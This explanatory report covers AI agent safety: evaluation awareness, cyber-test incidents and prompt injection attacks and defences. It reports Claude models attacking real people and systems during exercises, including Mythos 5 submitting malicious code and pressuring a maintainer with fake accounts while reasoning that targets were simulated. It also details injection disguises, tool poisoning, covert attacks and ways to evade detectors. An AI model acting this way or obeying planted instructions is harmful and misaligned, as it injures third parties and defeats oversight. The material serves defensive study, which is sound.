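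Models are much worse at this bookkeeping than at writing the reply. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 software environments. For each call, the model received the environment's state *s*, the call *a* and the tool's code *c*. It had to predict the reply *o* and the changes to the state, Δ:

(o, Δ) = f(s, a, c)

The experimenters ran the code to get the right answers. When a call changed nothing, the models got the resulting state right at least 99% of the time. When a call changed something, they got it right only 10–23% of the time, and with five changes no model exceeded 4%.

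On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The payment agent would read a flawless confirmation and might find the problem only when a later lookup showed the invoice as unpaid.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong timestamp makes the whole state count as wrong and no model can work out a clock reading from code. The models also answered without written reasoning. But they received the correct state before every call, whereas a simulator in a long session may have to remember it. Simulated environments therefore probably contain contradictions, although Liu and colleagues didn't test whether agents notice them. Testers can avoid most of these contradictions by running real software with invented data.

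### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in the model's written reasoning, its answers to direct questions and its internal states, and the three methods can give very different figures.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the first two. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 cybersecurity challenges simulated by another model. The challenges tested alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The rate at which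 it suspected a test while working could be higher than 2%, because models don't write down everything that affects their actions, and lower than 45%, because the question may have prompted the idea.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures on internal states from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the tested model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

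These figures leave out cases where the model suspected a test but did nothing differently, and they don't give the direction of the change. As cheema points out, the system card offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness alters the model's behaviour, which readers need to judge the other safety results.

Suspecting that tool results are fabricated is different from suspecting an alignment test. In AISI's simulated challenges, every tool result was fabricated. The table shows how often each model wrote that its results were fabricated, and how often it attempted the last step of an attack on someone outside the exercise.

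| Model | Wrote that tool results were fabricated | Attempted the last step of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Under 10% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 10% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Under 10% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Under 10% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Under 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 10% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was right far more often than the other models, but this doesn't show that it's a good detector, because the evaluation had no real environments. A model that called everything fake would have scored 100%. Measuring false alarms would require counting how often each model calls real tasks fake.

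The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5 in this table. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

### The cues models cite

To judge whether an environment is real or a test, models cite technical details such as security certificates, download addresses, request limits and the regular timing of automated traffic. They can interpret the same detail as evidence for either conclusion. In one passage of its reasoning, Mythos 5 took a valid certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where developers share code, but in another it dismissed the certificate and the site's project statistics as simulated.

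Opus 5 had used a tool to check a certificate, and it considered that the tool's "ok" might be invented. Checking a certificate normally gives good evidence of who is at the other end of a connection, but it gives none when a simulator writes the result.

Real software can give better clues, because people leave traces in it. In April 2026, AISI put an agent built on OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

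### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

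In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

The environment was partly staged and partly real. Mythos 5 was right that it was in a test, but it wrongly described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. An agent in this position has to judge each part of its environment separately.

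AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools. The researchers took the summary the agent had of its earlier steps just before it submitted the code, added statements that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, and let the agent continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and within the rules.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 statements. A section telling it not to attack changed its behaviour far more than this evidence about what was real. With that section added to the 16 statements, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

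### What did the model believe?

In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI didn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The October report leans towards "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task.

The best evidence for this is a list by Järviniemi and colleagues of 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that models gave when asked about the maintainer. All 15 favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human developers who use such assistants have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. If Mythos 5 had only been bad at weighing evidence, some of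 its errors should have favoured a real maintainer.

This doesn't establish that the model secretly knew the truth, because its answers to direct questions came from separate runs. Those answers show what it could conclude when asked, which may differ from what guided its actions. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

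The replay was also a simulation, so a model that recognized this might have attacked because it correctly judged that nobody would be harmed. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part for that reason. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which rarely wrote in the larger evaluation that its tool results were fabricated, but its written reasoning is also the only evidence that it rarely suspected this.

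### Real observations taken for fake

The opposite error is to reject genuine observations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had most reason to trust the instructions in their prompts, but these wrongly said there was no internet access. A configuration mistake had left it on, and the tool outputs were authentic.

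In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later showed the tool outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely than the original had been to read them as signs of a real system. The model could interpret the evidence, but did so less well in the middle of a task that depended on the answer.

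An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped its attack. This may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

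In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack because they believed their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. When the researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Readings of the model's internal states weakly suggested that it sometimes expressed more confidence than those states reflected.

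These incidents don't show how often agents wrongly reject genuine results. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, but an agent can disbelieve a genuine result without breaking into anything. The bias also affects oversight. One monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

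In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which makes these models hard to assess as well. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because models have also claimed that real deployments were simulated.

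### False alarms when forgeries are rare

An agent could try to protect itself by being more suspicious of everything it reads. Let *f* be the share of observations that are forged, *t* the share of forgeries that the agent rejects and *a* the share of genuine observations that it rejects. Then

wrong rejections / caught forgeries = (1 − f) · a / (f · t)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one observation in 1,000 is forged, and that the agent rejects 90% of forgeries and 1% of genuine observations. Out of 100,000 observations, it would catch 90 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly reject 999 genuine results, or about 11 for every forgery caught. It would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.09% to wrongly reject only as many genuine results as the forgeries it catches. The same calculation applies to filters for planted instructions.

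The usefulness of the alarms depends on how the agent responds to them. If every observation were a $4,800 invoice and a $10 phone call could establish whether a flagged invoice was genuine, the agent would spend $10,890 on calls and prevent $432,000 in thefts. If it instead refused to pay the flagged invoices, it would leave 999 honest suppliers unpaid.

When Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with prior knowledge, the agents adopted false answers 7.8 percentage points less often, but their accuracy with genuine results also fell by 3.3 points. If avoiding a false answer matters as much as keeping a right one, the instruction helps only when more than about 30% of search results are false, which is true of few real search tools.

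The same reasoning applies to whole environments, and training could make the problem worse. Suppose some cue appears in 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks. If 90% of a model's training environments were staged, an environment with the cue would have a 99.3% chance of being a test. In a deployment where one session in 1,000 is a test, a session with the cue has only a 1.6% chance of being one. A model that kept its expectations from training would dismiss real users as fictional. Nobody has shown that this explains the incidents, but it is one way a model that detects tests well in training could misjudge real tasks in deployment.

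An agent doesn't have to know whether it is in a test before it acts. It is safer to assume the situation is real, since that adds at most a little unnecessary caution, while wrongly assuming a test can harm people. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, the model may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. This advice is sound for an environment as a whole but not for every record in it, since an agent that treats a forged account number as real will send money to a thief.

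## What happens when a tool output contains instructions?

Leading AI models now ignore most planted instructions, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. In tests published in mid-2026, the chance of at least one of 15 attempts succeeding was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Some successful attacks leave no trace in the agent's reply to its user. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on many commercial products, but there is much less public evidence of actual damage.

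### From a name to a benchmark

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. The name comes from SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Many people now use the term for users who trick a chatbot themselves. That is a different problem, because the user of a hijacked agent is usually the victim.

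Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The attacker leaves instructions in a web page or email and waits for someone's application to read them, without ever prompting the model directly.

Two benchmarks followed in 2024. InjecAgent had 1,054 test cases in which a tool result contained a planted instruction, and an agent built on GPT-4 obeyed it in about 24% of them. AgentDojo made the test more realistic by having agents work through whole tasks in a simulated bank, travel agency, office and Slack workspace. It pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used a version with 949 such pairs.

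After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated environment to see what the agent did. AgentDojo then reports three figures:

- **Usefulness without an attack** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- **Usefulness under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

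Usefulness is scored as well because an agent can get the best possible attack success rate, 0%, by doing nothing. If the payment agent from the invoice example stops work when it sees a suspicious line, the attack fails, but the supplier doesn't get paid. If it pays the supplier but also sends out the ledger, the attack succeeds.

### How a line in a record becomes an action

In version (c) of the invoice example, the supplier's record is correct but contains an added instruction for the agent to send the company's ledger to an outside address. Someone with a login to the supplier's profile page could type that instruction into a notes field. Google lists emails, documents and calendar invites as other ways such instructions can reach an agent.

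The planted instruction has no effect until a user asks the agent to pay the invoice and the lookup brings the instruction into the prompt. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it sends an email with the ledger attached and then pays the invoice. Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful if any tool call in the run serves the attacker's goal.

A blunt command to send the ledger looks out of place in a supplier's record, so attackers disguise it. They might present emailing the ledger as a normal step in paying an invoice. They might use a fake error message to claim that the lookup failed and that sending the ledger will fix it. Or they might claim that the payment can't go through until an auditor has the ledger.

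These disguises exploit agents' need to follow some of the directions in tool outputs. Real tools often return useful directions, such as a request to resend a date in a different format, and an agent that ignored them all would fail at many ordinary tasks. The agent has to follow only the directions that serve the user's task, so the attacker writes the planted line to look like one of them.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested disguises of this kind on agents that manage computer networks. Half of the attacks openly told the agent to ignore policy or skip approval. The other half faked approvals, emergencies, updates to operating manuals or a vendor's authority. Three small models with no defences chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. Each run tested only one tool choice, and the attacks didn't adapt to the models.

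Some disguised instructions are false statements of fact. If an attacker writes a note saying a manager has approved a change, the agent has reason to make the change even without a planted command. Training the agent to ignore commands in tool text wouldn't fix this. The agent would have to look up the approval in a system the attacker can't edit.

### Which disguises work

Lee and colleagues compared several disguises on AgentDojo, using four older models with no defences. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

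| Disguise | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a plain command) | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| System notice | 3.0% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Urgent note from the user | 37.6% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 41.8% |
| Fake conversation turns | 17.1% | 32.1% | 17.5% | Not tested |

The attacker's goals were the same in every row, so most of the difference in success rates came from the wording around them. On Gemini, a note that appeared to come from the user worked about 15 times as often as a plain command. This fits the evidence that models judge a text's source partly by its style.

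It also means that an attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacks used to test it. Someone who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only with plain commands would have found it fairly safe.

### Private data and a way out

The harm a successful attack can do depends on the agent's tools. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

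The payment agent has all three, since it can open the ledger, read records that suppliers can edit, and send email. An attacker needs the agent to have ledger access because it has nothing else worth stealing, and needs an outgoing channel to receive what the agent reads.

However, removing the email tool from the payment agent may leave other, easily overlooked ways to send data out. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can leak data, even if it only loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. A link can do the same if the user clicks it.

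The combination can also arise by accident. MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and a company might connect one server for its accounts and another for web browsing. The first gives the agent private data, and the second gives it untrusted content and a way to send data out. Neither server is dangerous by itself, but an agent connected to both can leak the company's accounts.

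The trifecta covers only data theft. A planted instruction to delete the ledger works without an outgoing channel, and one to pay a second invoice requires only the payment tool. The false account number in version (b) works without private data or an extra action.

### Malicious tool descriptions

Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description, which is in the model's context whether or not the agent ever uses the tool.

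The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description also included instructions for the model to read a private file and pass the contents as an extra argument. Calling the tool then sent the contents to whoever ran the server, so the attack worked without an email tool or web browser. Users might not notice, because an application may show them only a tool's name or a shortened description.

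A malicious tool description can also interfere with tools from other servers. For example, a currency converter's description might include a rule that every payment made through the accounts server requires a copy of the ledger. The payment agent might follow this rule even if it never converts currency. Checking the accounts server's output wouldn't help, because that server is not malicious and its replies are authentic.

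The instruction hierarchy may offer less protection against a poisoned tool description than against text planted in a tool result. OpenAI's gpt-oss format puts tool definitions in the developer message, which ranks above the user, and ranks tool results lowest. A model that followed this ranking perfectly could still obey a poisoned description, because the scaffold has put a third party's text in a trusted position.

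Reading the descriptions before installing a server catches some of these attacks. However, the server can send different descriptions later, and the official registry has no record of such changes. The client could store a copy of each approved description and ask the user to approve the description again if the server changes it.

### Attacks that the user never sees

The usual attack success rate leaves out whether the user could have noticed the attack. Lee and colleagues split it into two parts:

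ASR = CSR + OSR

The covert success rate (CSR) is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds and the agent's final reply contains no sign of it. The overt success rate (OSR) is the share in which the attack succeeds and the reply reveals it. After a covert attack, the payment agent would report only that it had paid the $4,800. After an overt one, it might add that it had also sent the ledger to an outside address. The company could then respond to the leak, though it would be too late to prevent it.

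Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks to see why the two outcomes differ. In 70.9% of the overt cases, the agent ended its run right after the attacker's task. In 67.7% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task first. They explain that agents of this type tend to summarize whatever they did last, so an agent that returns to the user's task can leave the attacker's task out of its reply without intending to deceive.

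They then designed an attack, ICoA, to produce this pattern. It presents the planted task as a follow-up request from the user and directs the agent to return to the original task afterwards. On all four models, ICoA had a higher covert success rate than any earlier attack. For example, the rate on Llama-3.3-70B rose from 11.8% with the urgent note to 23.8% with ICoA.

But a higher covert rate can come from more successes or from better hiding. Dividing the covert rate by the overall success rate separates the two:

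| Model | Urgent note: succeeded | Share hidden | ICoA: succeeded | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 79% | 55.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 54% | 32.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 50% | 38.5% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 83% | 47.8% | 80% |

On three of the four models, ICoA hid a smaller share of its successes than the older attack did, by margins ranging from slight to clear. Its advantage on those models came from succeeding more often. It hid a larger share only on Llama.

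Telling agents to return to the user's task seems to help hide attacks that they would otherwise report. When Lee and colleagues added this instruction to the attack with fake conversation turns, the hidden share on Llama rose from about 8% to 70%. When they added it to the urgent note, the hidden share rose from 54% to 66% on Llama but barely changed on the other three models.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply revealed the attack. They found that its verdicts agreed well with those of another model and human reviewers, although the human reviewers didn't check every condition. The experiments also ended after one reply, whereas a real user might notice the theft later in the conversation.

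The company in the invoice example should check the scaffold's log of tool calls, which would show the email with the ledger attached regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply.

### Success rates for recent models

The security company Gray Swan runs competitions to hijack agents and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published results on this benchmark, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports OpenAI's. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

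| Model | Published by | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had different results in the two companies' tests, so the tests were not identical. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools, and ran Astra with its safeguards on. As a rough comparison, Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's in the same company's test, and Astra's is about a third of Sol's in the other. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

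The attacks in this benchmark come from an existing collection, so nobody rewrote them after seeing how Opus 5 or Astra replied. OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% on GPT-6 Astra. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol was 2.87%, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

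OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the model had practised against this kind of attacker. An unfamiliar attacker could succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such figures are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

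Browser agents have improved the most. Prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

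Attacks that are adapted to the model succeed much more often than a fixed collection of attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Google DeepMind's methods for testing this, which generates planted texts, tries them on the model, discards the failures and develops the promising ones further. SecurityWeek reports that in an email task, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Those models are now old, but newer ones also have weaknesses that a fixed collection can miss. For example, Edelman and colleagues' fake user messages nearly always fooled Opus 5 when the tool output's format favoured the attacker.

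### From one attempt to many

A small success rate per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.21%, GPT-Red's rate against Astra, this gives 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000.

However, real attempts are not independent, and published results show how much this matters. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures are for the graphical interface without safeguards.

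| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is below the prediction every time. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 40% after ten attempts. But the true figure is only about 10%, because repeated attempts still fail in those nine scenarios.

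This helps a defender only if the attacker keeps using the same methods. The adaptive attacker in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment started with a 0.67% success rate and had up to 45 tries. The formula gives a 26% chance of success over that many tries, but the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios because it learned from each failure.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If 10,000 companies' agents each read one planted instruction that works 0.2% of the time, the expected number of successes is 20, even if the attempts aren't independent. A success rate that looks negligible to one company can still make the attack worthwhile for an attacker who doesn't care which company it works on.

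### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown that planted instructions work on products people use. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cross, it let an attacker extract data without any action by the user. The attack began with an email, which Copilot could later read while answering an unrelated question.

A second demonstration from 2025 used GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub project. The researchers planted one that led an agent to read the user's private projects and copy information from them into a public pull request (a proposed code change). The server alone provided all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

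Planted instructions can also affect physical devices. Nassi, Cohen and Yair put them in emails and calendar invitations. When a user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it could switch on an appliance in the user's home or start a video recording of the user. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. After they told Google and it added protections, they lowered the ratings to between very low and medium.

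0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes another case, in which an instruction planted in an email made Gemini put a false statement in its summary of a user's unread messages. The statement seemed to come from Gemini itself, so the user had little reason to suspect the sender. This put the user in the same position as the agent in version (b).

These were all demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws so that companies could fix them. Willison lists more than a dozen others between April 2023 and June 2025, including ones in ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. That stopped the theft but didn't make the model any less likely to follow planted instructions.

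Evidence of real attacks is more limited. Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were already using a closely related method, trying to plant promotional memories in assistants. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents with indirect prompt injection. Neither report establishes that anyone lost money or data.

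Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the estimate is based on actual breaches, some companies have already suffered serious losses, but an average doesn't show how many. The number of known victims may also be too low, because someone whose agent replied normally after a covert attack wouldn't know to report it.

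## Can models and filters be trained to resist planted instructions?

Trained models and filters stop most of the attacks their developers test, but attackers who adapt to a defence usually get past it. In October 2025, researchers broke 12 published defences, most of them with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training a model against an attacker that keeps learning has since worked better, although unfamiliar attackers still get through more often than the one used in training. None of these defences checks whether a stated fact is true, so they wouldn't stop the false account number in version (b) of the invoice example.

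### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to deploy changes only the prompt. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed marking outside text so that the model can recognize it. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a chosen character, so a planted line might reach the model as "send^the^ledger^to^this^address". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

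Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack, an instruction to forget previous instructions and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half the time. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero when the task was to summarize a document. Datamarking did not measurably lower performance on four language benchmarks. With encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well.

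Shi and colleagues tested a version of the marking that inserts a marker every eight characters, and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's trigger phrases. A model that reacts to "ignore previous instructions" may not react to the same phrase in pieces. The marks may therefore not work by teaching the model where text came from, and there is little reason to expect them to protect against an attack that doesn't need such phrases.

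Prompt sandwiching, another defence of this kind, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The payment agent would read the supplier's record and then read again that its job is to pay $4,800.

### Training a model to prefer the user's task

Developers can also change the model itself. *StruQ* (2024) separates each input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, with special tokens marking the boundary. A filter removes those tokens from the data, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, so an attacker can't forge a boundary. Training then uses inputs *x* that contain planted instructions, and minimizes

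L = −log p(y₁ | x)

where y₁ is the correct response to the user. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give that response.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this isn't enough. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, so making the correct one more likely does little to make the attacker's preferred one less likely. Their method therefore trains the model on both kinds of response. In their example, the user asks for a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers, followed by the planted question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The desirable response is the function, and the undesirable one is "No, dinosaurs are extinct." Both responses come from existing training data, so nobody has to write or grade them.

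SecAlign minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the desirable response as likely as before but lowers the log probability of the undesirable one by 20, the loss falls to 0.13.

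In the main test, the planted instruction was to print "Hacked!", and the strongest attacks used the model's weights to search for extra characters that made the model follow the instruction. Those attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ lowered the rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. SecAlign didn't reduce the models' general usefulness, while StruQ lowered Llama's usefulness score by about 4.5 points.

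Instruction-hierarchy training also teaches a model which source to follow, but according to Chen and colleagues, the training doesn't use examples of undesirable responses. They tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI reportedly trained this way, and it obeyed 1% of attacks that told it to ignore its previous instructions. They couldn't run the stronger attacks because they had no access to its weights.

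### Filters and their false alarms

A detector inspects text before the agent acts on it. Many detectors are small language models that score each text and block it if the score is too high. It is hard to catch attacks without also blocking harmless text. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its tests, Meta's PromptGuard missed 8.7% of attacks but flagged 40.3% of harmless texts. A detector from the company Protect AI flagged only 10.1% of harmless texts but missed 75.9% of attacks.

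PIShield, their own detector, reads a language model's internal state. It passes the outside text through the model, takes the hidden state *h* of the last token at one layer, and computes

P(attack | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

PIShield flags the text if the result is above 0.5. Zou and colleagues fitted *w* and *b* using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with added instructions, and chose the layer that best separated the two groups. It flagged 0.5% of harmless texts, missed 1.4% of attacks and took about 0.03 seconds per text. But it looks for any instruction in the data, so it might flag a tool's harmless request to resend a date in another format.

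### A detector that has to obey the attacker

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness as an alarm. The software gives a detection model an instruction such as "Repeat DGDSGNH once while ignoring the following text", followed by the outside text. The random string is a secret key. Writing *g* for the detection model, *s(k)* for the instruction with key *k*, and *x* for the outside text, the rule is

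flag x if g(s(k)‖x) ≠ k

If the text contains a planted instruction, the model should follow that instruction and fail to repeat the key.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a flaw in the design. The method catches an attack only when the detection model obeys it, which lets the attacker choose the model's answer. In the invoice example, the attacker could plant an instruction to repeat the key if the prompt asks for one, and otherwise to send the ledger. The detection model would return the key, so the software would pass the record as clean. The payment agent's prompt doesn't ask for a key, so the agent would send the ledger.

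Attacks of this kind lowered the detection rate to as little as 1.5% and succeeded up to 88% of the time, without access to the model's weights. A longer or more random key wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to know it. Training the detection model to be easier to hijack, as a system called DataSentinel does, doesn't help either, because such a model also follows the attacker's conditional instruction more reliably.

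### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of these defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 defences in four ways. The first used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the text would affect the model's output. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they worked. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising attacks. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants.

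All four methods propose an attack, test how well it works, keep what succeeds and try again. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to succeed. The table gives the best results from the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
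| RPO | Adds an optimized prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
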